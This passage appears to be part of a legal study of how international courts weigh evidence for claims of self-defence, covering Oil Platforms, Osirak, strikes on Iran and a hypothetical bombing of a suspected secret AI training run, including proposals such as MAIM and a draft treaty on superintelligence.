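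Syria denied that the building was a reactor. By the time inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new structure. The inspectors found uranium particles that Syria's declared stocks could not explain. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

The Syrian evidence held up best, although it came out last. Early disclosure helped outsiders test the claims about Iraq, but the claims were still inaccurate and the invasion went ahead. At Al-Shifa, outsiders had to trust an undisclosed agent and a laboratory result that they could not repeat. The photographs of Al Kibar, in Syria, showed physical features that experts could compare with a known reactor, and inspectors could collect traces from the site.

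Even so, proof that the building was a reactor would not have met the first requirement of self-defence, because Syria had not attacked Israel with it. The strike also destroyed much of the evidence, and Syria removed more. Under the reasoning in Corfu Channel, Syria's conduct after the strike could count against it. Israel would have found it harder to rely on that reasoning if its own bombs had destroyed the only proof.

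## Acting on a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong

Some officials who relied on the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons believed it. A government that pleads self-defence can make a similar mistake by blaming the wrong country for an attack or by expecting an attack that nobody was planning. If the case reaches a court, the judges have to decide whether to assess the government's use of force by what it reasonably believed at the time or by the facts they find years later.

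### Which facts counted in Oil Platforms

In Oil Platforms, the International Court of Justice was mainly concerned with what had happened. In paragraph 57, it asked whether the United States had shown that it "was the victim" of an Iranian armed attack, not whether American officials had good reason to think so on 19 October 1987.

The judges' use of evidence fits that reading. The two Kuwaiti officers gave their statements about the missile in May 1997, so nobody in Washington could have relied on them before the raid. If only the government's belief had mattered, the statements would have been almost irrelevant. But the judges examined them as evidence of where the missile had come from, and counted the ten-year delay against them. In January 2003 the judges also admitted an American expert report written two months earlier, along with an Iranian expert's comments on it.

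The documents from the Reshadat platforms are a clearer example. American forces found them during the raid, so the documents cannot have influenced the decision to attack. The judges considered them anyway. The American evidence did not convince the judges, but they did not say that any of it had come too late. A government may therefore defend a strike with evidence it discovers afterwards, and its opponent may use later evidence against it.

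A government's doubts about the need for force can still count against it, even though a sincere belief in that need is not a defence. The judges took the lack of any American protest about the platforms as a sign that the United States had not seen attacking them as necessary.

The table compares three possible tests for a state that strikes a country it blames for an attack. A state that passes one of them would still have to meet the other conditions of self-defence.

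| Did the government have good grounds for its belief? | Had that country attacked it? | Later-found facts decide | Reasonable belief decides | Both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Yes | No | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| No | Yes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| No | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Oil Platforms suggests that a claim of self-defence fails if the state acted on a reasonable but mistaken belief, though the judges did not have to decide the point. The United States maintained to the end that Iran had fired the missile, so it never argued that it had made an understandable mistake about who was responsible.

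### The argument for excusing a reasonable mistake

A government has to decide with the information it has. In *The indispensable mental element of justification*, a work of philosophy, Steinhoff (2020) argues that a test based purely on the facts cannot guide anyone's actions, because people can act only on what they know. This is a good objection to the "later-found facts" column, but it does not support excusing mistakes. Steinhoff requires a belief to be both justified and true, as in the last column, so a reasonable mistake fails that test too.

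A second argument is that it would be unfair to blame a state for a reasonable mistake that the other state caused, for example by disguising its forces or boasting of weapons it did not have. Criminal courts in many countries acquit a person who used force because he reasonably but wrongly thought that someone was attacking him. The comparison is limited because a criminal court decides whether to punish a person, while a court hearing a dispute between states mostly decides who must bear a loss.

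States have responded inconsistently to such mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. Iran sued, but the two governments settled in 1996 before the Court ruled, with the United States paying the victims' families but not accepting legal responsibility. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021) notes that governments took contradictory positions in the Security Council on the 1988 shooting. It concludes that a customary rule excusing honest mistakes is at best "emerging".

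Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, has surveyed how states treat mistakes of fact in several branches of international law, including human rights and the law of war. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an entry in a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre, cites his survey and the passage in *Oil Platforms* on objective necessity. It adds that a mistaken act may be an unlawful use of force.

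Iran is now on the other side of such a dispute, because its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Babel's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash* reports that Iran told the International Court of Justice its military had done so "inadvertently and due to human error", while expecting an American attack. Iran brought the case in April 2025 against Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom, according to the Kyiv Independent. Iran disputes the power of the UN's civil aviation body to hear those countries' complaint, so the judges may never consider the question of mistake.

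Even a ruling on a downed airliner would be an uncertain guide to planned strikes, which usually allow more time to assess the evidence. The crew of the Vincennes had a few minutes to identify an approaching aircraft, while the United States took three days to respond to the missile that hit the Sea Isle City.

### The argument for leaving the risk with the state that strikes

The International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility supports this position. It says that a state bears the risk of misjudging the situation when it takes countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful responses, short of force, to another state's breach. It says the same is true of other justifications, and the Commission's list of these includes self-defence. The commentary is not binding, but it applies directly to the question.

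If a reasonable mistake made a strike lawful, the innocent state it hit would probably have no right to defend itself, because the force used against it would be lawful. Neither side would be breaking the law, and each could continue fighting.

Lawyers can avoid this result by separating a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves the act unlawful but spares the actor some or all of the consequences. Vidmar applies this distinction to the law on force and treats self-defence as a justification. He sees a serious difficulty in adding excuses, because no court has compulsory jurisdiction over all states to consider them case by case. Without such a court, each government would decide whether its own mistake was reasonable.

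A rule based on reasonable belief would also help a government with secret intelligence less than it seems to. To show that its belief was reasonable, the government would have to explain what it knew and how it knew it, which is the information it wants to protect. It might find it easier to prove the facts themselves, using documents seized in the strike, inspectors' findings or the other side's admissions.

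The second position describes the present law better. It fits the Court's burden of proof, and it does not make an innocent country bear the loss from another government's error. Whether the mistake was reasonable is more naturally considered when deciding what the mistaken state must pay.

### What a mistaken state would have to pay

A state must ordinarily make full reparation for the injury its unlawful act causes. The law of state responsibility does not generally require fault, so an honest mistake does not remove this duty. The International Law Commission's articles leave open whether a state with a valid justification should compensate others for material loss. A state that made a reasonable mistake could therefore have to pay compensation even if the law came to accept the mistake as an excuse.

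Writers on downed airliners have proposed different rules. The RMLNLU Law Review article suggests strict liability, which would make the state responsible for its mistake however careful it was. Regojo Montero (2022), in a student thesis, proposes that a reasonable mistake should reduce the reparation the state owes. The table compares these proposals with the two ways of excusing the mistake.

| How the law treats a reasonable mistake | Is the strike lawful? | Could the innocent state claim self-defence? | Who bears the loss? |
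|---|---|---|---|
| As a justification | Yes | Probably not | The innocent state, unless compensation is owed anyway |
| As an excuse | No | Yes, if it meets the usual conditions | Unsettled |
| As a reason to reduce reparation | No | Yes, if it meets the usual conditions | Both states |
| As irrelevant (strict liability) | No | Yes, if it meets the usual conditions | The state that struck |

Whether a government must pay for a reasonable mistake also affects how carefully it checks its evidence. Suppose it is 75% sure that it has identified the attacker, and a strike on the wrong country would do 200 million dollars of damage. Under strict liability, its expected bill is 25% of 200 million, or 50 million dollars. Spending 10 million on further investigation to raise its certainty to 90% would cut that bill to 20 million, which is 30 million less. If the law instead regards 75% as reasonable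 and excuses the mistake completely, the government has no financial reason to investigate.

This incentive is weak in practice, because few such cases reach a court and a powerful state can refuse to pay. The deaths a mistaken strike causes also matter more than the compensation. But a rule that excuses every reasonable mistake would still encourage governments to stop checking their evidence once they had just enough to make their belief reasonable.

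### The Caroline formula and imminence

A government may also strike before anyone has attacked it. The classic statement of when it may do so comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837, a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River at night and seized the Caroline, an American steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. The force set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died.

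Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also could not be unreasonable or excessive. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it.

Taken literally, the formula would rule out almost any carefully planned strike, because planning is a form of deliberation. Many lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence therefore ask whether an attack is imminent, using a wider set of factors. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published an influential list in 2012:

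- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the expected attack is part of a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would cause;
- the likelihood of a later opportunity to act effectively with less harm to others.

Under his approach, a state need not know exactly where or how the attack will come, but it must have a "reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an armed attack is imminent". The legal journal *JUSTICE* quotes this phrase in discussing terrorist threats.

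Bethlehem was writing about armed groups, which can hide and strike without warning. The last factor, whether there will be a later opportunity to act, makes most sense for such groups because a government may have only one chance to stop them before they disappear. A nuclear plant stays in one place and inspectors can visit it, so a government needs more evidence to argue that it will have no later opportunity.

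Some lawyers do not accept even the imminence test. According to Middle East Eye, Milanovic distinguishes three positions: some lawyers would allow force to prevent a distant but grave threat, others only against an imminent attack, and others only after an attack has occurred. He says most international lawyers regard the first as "legally untenable".

The International Court of Justice has not decided whether a state may use force against an imminent attack. In paragraph 194 of the Nicaragua judgment, it expressed no view because neither side had raised the question. It did the same in paragraph 143 of Armed Activities, after Uganda insisted that it had not acted in anticipation of an attack. The Court later said in that judgment that force may not be used to protect "perceived security interests". This counts against preventive strikes, but does not settle what a state may do when an attack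 is hours away.

### Proving what another state was about to do

A state that strikes first has to prove that an attack was coming, without the damaged ship, crater or witness that a past attack may leave behind. If its strike succeeds, the attack it has to prove will never take place.

Capability is the easiest part to prove, since satellites can photograph missiles and inspectors can measure uranium. The intention to use them is much harder to prove, because the evidence may be a conversation among a few leaders, and leaders can change their minds. The state claiming self-defence must also show that it could not safely have waited. Suppose judges think it 95% likely that a country had the necessary weapons, 60% likely that its leaders had decided to attack if it had them, and 50% likely that the strike was the last chance to stop them if they had decided. The probability of all three is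 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 29%, although the evidence of the weapons is nearly conclusive.

Public threats do not easily make up for this missing evidence. In *Oil Platforms*, the Iranian president's threat did not prove Iran's responsibility, and a threat is even weaker evidence when no attack has followed.

The distinction between belief and fact also changes when a state strikes to prevent a future attack, because judges cannot later establish that the attack would have happened. They can establish what was true on the day of the strike, such as whether missiles were fuelled or an order existed, and then ask what a reasonable government should have predicted. Anyone who accepts anticipatory self-defence therefore has to give reasonable belief some role, but need not excuse a government's mistakes about the facts on which it based its prediction.

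### Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel argued that Iraq meant to produce nuclear weapons for use against it, and that this was the last safe opportunity to act because bombing the reactor once it was running would spread radioactive material.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency had told the Security Council that its safeguards there were working satisfactorily. On 19 June the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to appropriate redress.

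The United States voted for the resolution. The Just Security article *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* quotes the American view that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack. The US government also said that a state's capacity to injure or destroy another could not by itself justify defensive force. Israel had strong evidence that the reactor existed and some reason to fear its purpose, but no evidence showing that an attack was coming.

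After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Supporters of Israel's 1981 strike on the reactor can say this confirms Iraq's intentions, but much of the programme began after the strike, which may itself have encouraged Iraq to pursue weapons in secret. The discovery therefore cannot show what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone.

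### Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Danny Danon, its ambassador to the United Nations, called the operation a "preventative strike" that used "the most advanced intelligence" (*Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?*, The Conversation). On 17 June Israel told the Security Council in a letter of an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. An article on Just Security notes that the letter did not expressly invoke self-defence or Article 51.

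The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June 2025. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) claims collective self-defence of Israel. It says the operation was meant to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop Iran "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". As evidence of Iran's intention, it cites the government's record of violence. Given that record, the letter argues, nobody had reason to believe the government's claims of peaceful purposes or to assume that it would not use a nuclear weapon.

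The International Atomic Energy Agency's findings supported some American and Israeli concerns. In May 2025 it estimated that Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, far more than ordinary power stations need and close to the level used in weapons. Iran had also failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. But the agency had no credible indications of a continuing organised weapons programme. After the Israeli attack its director, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

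The findings were good evidence of Iran's capability and of a breach of its duties to the inspectors, but not of a decision to make a bomb, let alone to attack Israel with one. According to another article on Just Security, Iran was probably breaking its nuclear obligations, but there is still good reason to consider force against a non-imminent threat unlawful. The article cites the reaction to Osirak.

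An alternative defence treats Israel's strike on Iran as a new phase of an existing conflict. An early analysis from the Israel Democracy Institute took this view, noting that Israel's first statements did not use the legal language of anticipatory self-defence. Iran had fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, so Israel could cite attacks that had already happened and that Iran did not deny. Necessity is harder to show, because the last of those attacks came eight months before the strike. Just Security's critique also notes that both followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or on Iran's allies.

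According to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, some lawyers argued that Israel and Iran were already in conflict and that waiting for an attack could be catastrophic. Mary Ellen O'Connell replied that an armed conflict requires an exchange of organised fighting, and that there was none when Israel struck. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) applies the usual burden of proof and concludes that there was no Iranian armed attack to answer. It regards the American strikes as unlawful too, because they depended on Israel's claim of self-defence. Legal scholars published a petition to the same effect on Völkerrechtsblog, a German law blog.

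Later evidence can help a state only if someone can collect it. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency after the strikes, so inspectors had less chance to establish what the sites had contained.

### The attacks on Iran from 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to the Russian state media report *Iran Files Arbitration Suit Against US in The Hague Over US Aggression* (Sputnik, 2026), they at first called the attack "preemptive" and cited Iran's nuclear programme. Meletis (2026) reports in *The attack on Iran at the UN* that both governments then invoked Article 51 in letters to the Security Council.

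The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) calls the operation the latest stage of a continuing armed conflict. It lists hostile acts since 1979, including more than 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Syria and Iraq between 2021 and 2024, which it attributes to Iranian forces and their allies. It also says that Iran had greatly expanded missile production since June 2025 to shield its efforts to rebuild its nuclear programme.

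Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, gave a fuller defence on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. He said that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He mainly argued that the fighting of June 2025 had only paused, and that the pause was not stable or permanent enough to end the conflict. In his view, a state in a continuing conflict need not show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate.

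He nevertheless offered factors for judging imminence: the power of nuclear weapons, the danger of missiles that could carry them, the other state's conduct and the likelihood of another opportunity to reduce the threat. He argued that a state cannot be required to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch. This resembles the argument for accepting weaker proof when the stakes are very high, and it has the same difficulty, because the government that wants to strike is also the one estimating the danger.

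The United States avoided having to prove what Iran was about to do by relying on past attacks. But militias carried out many of the attacks it listed, so it would have to connect those attacks to Iran closely enough to satisfy the Nicaragua test. Supplying arms does not meet that test. Uganda failed to establish a similar connection in Armed Activities.

The passage of time is a greater obstacle. In Oil Platforms the judges looked for a new attack to justify the second American operation, although it came only six months after the first and tension in the Gulf had continued. According to Just Security's critique of the statement, Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country between June 2025 and the new operation.

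The critique also argues that he confuses two bodies of law. The rules on when an armed conflict exists decide whether the Geneva Conventions protect soldiers and civilians, and the capture of a single soldier may be enough to start a conflict. Such a small event could hardly give a state a lasting right to wage war. The critique adds that President Trump had declared an "Official END" to the war in June 2025. It also disputes that diplomacy had failed, because Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that talks would continue the following week.

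On proportionality, Rubinstein relied on William Taft's reply to the Oil Platforms judgment. Taft argued that a state may use the force reasonably needed to deter future attacks. The judges had compared the American response with the damage already suffered, and a court that followed them would have difficulty accepting Rubinstein's approach.

Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* recalls that Trump had also claimed the June 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. A government that says the other side has since rebuilt needs evidence of the rebuilding. Bocconi University published an assessment stating that the International Atomic Energy Agency had given no evidence of an imminent Iranian offensive nuclear capability.

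According to a Just Security article from the first days of the 2026 war, a broad consensus was forming among international lawyers that the operation went beyond self-defence. Iran's ambassador said the strikes did "not meet any of the criteria for self-defense", L'Orient Today reported. According to the Center for Israel Education, the Security Council's resolution of 11 March instead condemned Iran's retaliation against Arab states and affirmed those states' right of self-defence. The United States could veto any resolution against its own strikes, whereas it had supported the resolution on Osirak.

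Governments' reactions matter because customary law depends partly on what states accept. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2025 that many legal experts were worried by some governments' apparent support for Israel's wide view of self-defence. Silence or political sympathy is weak evidence that a government accepts a new legal rule, but repeated claims without objection could gradually change the law.

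### Cases that Iran has announced

Iran can no longer sue the United States at the International Court of Justice under the 1955 treaty it used in Oil Platforms. The United States ended that treaty after giving notice in 2018, and it had already withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

Iran has turned instead to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, which the two countries created in 1981 to settle disputes after the hostage crisis. According to Voice of Vienna's *Tehran Takes US to Hague Court Over Sanctions and Strikes*, which relies on Iranian media, Case A-34 seeks full compensation for the strikes of June 2025, among other things. Iran says the United States broke its 1981 promise not to intervene in Iranian affairs. As in Oil Platforms, judges might come to consider a plea of self-defence in a case brought under a treaty on another subject.

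According to Iranian state television, a Tehran court held its first hearing on 13 September 2026 in a lawsuit by victims' families, with 352,983 people seeking justice (Press TV, *First court hearing held over first US-Israeli war on Iran*, 2026). In November, Iranian officials said they were also suing the United States, Jordan and Gulf states over the attacks (Israel National News, *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states*, 2026). Majid Ansari, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs, spoke of cases in the United States and four European countries (The Yeshiva World, *LEGAL OFFENSIVE*).

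## Testing a strike on a suspected AI project

Governments that have bombed foreign sites for fear of what they might produce have usually targeted nuclear sites. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect governments to treat the most advanced AI projects the same way, and others have drafted treaty clauses that would allow such strikes. The International Court of Justice has never heard such a case, so assessing how a plea of self-defence would fare requires applying the three judgments to hypothetical facts.

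### Proposals for stopping a rival's project

The most widely discussed proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They expect these powers to prevent this by force, through cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs.

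Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that under MAIM, states would respond to a rival's bid for dominance mainly with "preventive sabotage" rather than retaliation. This matters in law because a country that destroys an unfinished AI project cannot claim to be answering an armed attack, as it could if it were retaliating after a nuclear strike.

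Critics have mostly asked whether the threat would keep the peace. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the stand-off would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and could sabotage it. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the threat depends on China preferring the risk of war to American domination, and on the United States preferring to give up some AI development rather than go to war with China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that covert sabotage may become impossible as AI projects become harder to penetrate. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be "dangerously unstable". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

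*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would permit such strikes. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and fear that a superintelligence nobody can control would cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Article XII would allow a member to take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that a state was developing superintelligence, or imminently intended to, even if that state had never signed. These actions include cyber operations, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force.

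Except in emergencies, a member would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Any force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not be a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the permitted operations as "narrow, targeted". *Article XII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about superintelligence, is almost the same text.

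Article XII invokes the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter but departs from the usual legal understanding of it. Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence ask whether an attack is imminent, whereas under the draft it would be enough that work on a superintelligence was imminent. The draft's standard of "credible evidence" also sounds weaker than the proof the Court has required. The acting state would have to publish its purpose, its target and its conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

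### A hypothetical strike

Suppose an engineer tells a foreign intelligence service that the data centre where he works has begun a secret training run. The service then intercepts messages in which two people discuss a "big run" that must finish by the end of the month. Satellite images show new cooling equipment, and shipping records show that thousands of AI chips went to the company that owns the building.

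The government that received this intelligence bombs the data centre, killing twelve technicians, and reports the strike to the Security Council as self-defence. The host state, where the data centre stood, says the centre was running ordinary commercial services. Both states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, neither belongs to an AI agreement, and the host state sues. The government that ordered the strike refuses to identify the engineer or explain how it intercepted the messages.

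The host state can prove the use of force from the report made by the state claiming self-defence. The claimant state must prove everything on the Court's checklist: that it was attacked, that the host state was responsible, that the attack was grave enough, and that its own strike was necessary, proportionate and aimed at a military target.

### What the intelligence could show

The table compares each kind of evidence with the closest finding in the three judgments.

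| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open | Closest finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and cooling | The building contains many AI chips | Whether they are training a new model or running an old one | The images of Fao were not clear enough to show that Iran had missile launchers there |
| Chip shipments | Who bought the chips | What the buyer did with them | The mines' serial numbers were "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" |
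| Images of the building | Its size and when work on it took place | Who controls it and for what purpose | Iran admitted a military presence at Reshadat, but the evidence did not show how significant it was |
| The engineer's account | A run had begun | Whether he was truthful and knew its purpose | The judges had "no means of assessing" intelligence that the United States withheld |
| Intercepted messages | Two people expected a run to finish | Who they were and what they meant | The judges could not interpret the Salvadoran rebels' code words without experts |

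The physical evidence would be strongest for a large site. A rack of AI chips can need more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for ordinary processors, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy. A big AI data centre therefore looks different from a warehouse of ordinary servers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

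By their figures, a run could also be over quickly. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations. If the work divided perfectly among more chips, 1,000 H100s would reach it in about twelve days. An intelligence service might not find the site in time, let alone collect evidence that would satisfy a court. But a run that only just crossed the limit might not be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. They also estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

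Showing from outside what the chips were doing would be harder. The same building can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. Scher and colleagues think reliable checks would, at least initially, require inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips. The claimant state in the hypothetical had no such access, and its bombs destroyed most of what an inspector could have examined later.

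The engineer and the messages would therefore be the main evidence that a secret run had taken place. They would support each other only if they were independent. If the two people in the messages were repeating a rumour that the engineer had started, the judges would have only one source. The judges could not check this, because the claimant state refused to say who was speaking or how it knew.

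### Whether the host government was behind the run

If a private company owned the data centre, the claimant state would have to connect it to the host government. The state might show that the government had provided land and cheap electricity, licensed the chips and bought the company's services, but many governments do this for data centres they do not direct. In Armed Activities, Uganda had trained and supported the Congolese rebel group MLC, but this did not make Uganda responsible for everything the group did.

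The rule from Corfu Channel would help the attacking state a little. A site that uses as much electricity as a town could hardly operate without the authorities' knowledge, so the judges might infer that the host government knew about it. But in 1949 the Court inferred only that Albania knew about the mines and refused to infer that it had helped to lay them. The gap between knowing that a company is training a large model and directing that work is wider still.

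Better evidence would be an order to start the run, a line for it in the defence budget or messages from an identified official giving instructions. An official's later admission would carry particular weight, as General Kazini's testimony did against Uganda. Intercepted messages from company managers would show what the company was doing, but the claimant state would still have to prove who had instructed it.

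### Whether building an AI system can be an armed attack

Even proof that the host government ordered a secret training run would not establish an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that supplying weapons to rebels who are already fighting is not an armed attack. A state that trains an AI system on its own territory and has not used it against anyone has done less to its neighbours than a state that arms rebels.

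In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen similarly find it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They present cyber sabotage as a possible way to slow China's progress, so they had no obvious reason to understate American rights. Their conclusion shows that competition in AI, however threatening, gives no right to use force. It does not settle the case of a single project that its opponents believe will produce superintelligence, because they were writing about a general race for technological leadership.

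Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the law for this limit. He argues that the rules on force deal with starting and fighting wars and neglect the peacetime development of military technology, including AI. On his account, the choices designers make before a war shape how soldiers later fight and can lead to violations of the laws of war. His criticism supports regulating military AI earlier. It does not make a neighbour's research an attack and, if anything, confirms that current law does not treat it as one.

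Breaching an AI agreement would not be an armed attack either. The other parties could complain, impose sanctions or take countermeasures short of force. The Charter prevails over other treaties when their obligations conflict, so a clause like Article XII could not simply override the ban on force, especially against a state that had never signed the agreement.

The legal difficulty depends on what the claimant state fears. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry mainly about a rival that would use superintelligence to dominate others. The claimant state could then at least identify a future attacker, but it would have to prove what the rival's leaders intended. Scher and colleagues worry most about a system that escapes everyone's control, including its makers'. Its makers would have caused a disaster, perhaps recklessly, but would not have attacked anyone. In Oil Platforms, the judges counted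 the lack of any specific aim against American ships as a weakness in the American case. A government that was endangering itself along with everyone else would be even harder to describe as an attacker.

The International Law Commission recognises a separate plea of necessity for a state that breaks a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril. That plea seems to fit the fear of an accident better than self-defence does. But the Commission excludes it for breaches of the most fundamental rules of international law, including the ban on aggression. Bombing another country's data centre would probably fall under that exclusion.

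### Multiplying the probabilities

The Court has left open whether a state may defend itself against an imminent attack. Suppose the judges accepted that it may, and thought it 90% likely that the secret run existed, 80% likely that the host government was directing it if it existed, and 30% likely that it would lead to an imminent armed attack if both were true. The probability of all three would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22%.

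The figures are invented, but they show which evidence would matter most.

| Evidence available to the judges | Run exists | Government directs it | Imminent armed attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | 90% | 80% | 30% | 22% |
| Clearer images and a second witness | 99% | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Host government admits the run and its control | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| A document suggesting a plan to attack | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |

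Clearer images and a second witness would raise the claim's overall probability by only two percentage points. Even a full admission that the government was running the project in secret would leave it at 30%, well short of the balance of probabilities. The document would raise it far more, and would probably also strengthen the evidence of government direction, since a government that plans to use a system in an attack is likely to control it. But at 58%, the claim would still fall short of the 80% assumed earlier for clear and convincing evidence.

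The 30% is also the figure the claimant state would find hardest to support. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it, which is why they base their limits on computation. If the builders do not know what their system will be able to do, a foreign intelligence service cannot find out by recruiting one of their engineers, though it may learn what they hope for and what their government would like to do with the system.

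The Court's treatment of Uganda suggests that the claimant state would still have to prove a date or a plan of attack, even if it argued that the system itself was too dangerous for such proof to be required. The judges rejected the Ugandan High Command's aims as mainly preventive, and they would probably say the same of an order to stop a rival from obtaining superintelligence.

### The argument that waiting may be too late

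A supporter of the strike can answer that the ordinary rule depends on the victim still being able to respond. A state that waits for missiles to be launched may suffer terrible losses, but it usually keeps an army, allies and a government. A rival with superintelligence might be able to disable all of these at once. Wildeford describes one premise of the debate as the ability to attack any adversary without risk of reprisal. If that premise is right, a right to self-defence that begins only after an attack is useless. Scher and colleagues likewise write that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

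The argument is serious, and some lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence have already moved towards it. Daniel Bethlehem's factors include whether a state will have another opportunity to act with less harm. If a training run may finish in two weeks, that opportunity may be short.

But the argument depends on knowing that this run would produce such power, which nobody can know. Each new model is likely to be more capable than the last, so a nervous government could describe every large run as the last one it could safely stop. If the feared harm is human extinction, the formula for weighing stakes also sets the evidence threshold so low that a rumour would meet it. The host state could use the same reasoning to justify bombing its rival's airfields first if it believed the rival was about to bomb its data centres.

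Israel made a similar argument for its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Supporters of a strike on an AI project can correctly say that a reactor could not have given Iraq lasting control over every other country. That difference concerns the size of the threat, whereas Israel lacked evidence that an attack was coming.

A strike might not remove the danger. The host government could restart the project at a better-hidden site, using its surviving chips and what its researchers had learned. If the strike only delayed the project, the claimant state would have to explain why sanctions, limits on chip sales or negotiations could not have delayed it about as long.

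The argument would be strongest if the claimant state had evidence that the host government had decided to use the system against it as soon as training ended. The claim would then resemble ordinary anticipatory self-defence, because there would be a plan, an opponent and a date. Without such evidence, the state would be asking judges to treat the possession of great power as an attack, which a court is unlikely to do on its own authority. Governments could change the rule by treaty or through consistent practice, but Article XII is so far only a proposal.

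### Necessity and proportionality

The Court would ask what the claimant state had tried before the strike. In Oil Platforms, the United States had not protested about the platforms, and the judges took this as a sign that destroying them was not necessary. In the hypothetical, the claimant state never complained to the host state about the data centre, asked to visit it or raised it at the Security Council.

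The claimant state could say that a complaint would have led the host state to move the chips and look for the engineer who informed on the project. That is a better explanation than any the United States seems to have offered for not complaining about the oil platforms, because chips are easier to move. But the claimant state could have raised its concern without mentioning the engineer, for instance by citing the building's size and power use, which are visible from outside. If the host state had then refused to discuss the site, its refusal would have been evidence for the claimant.

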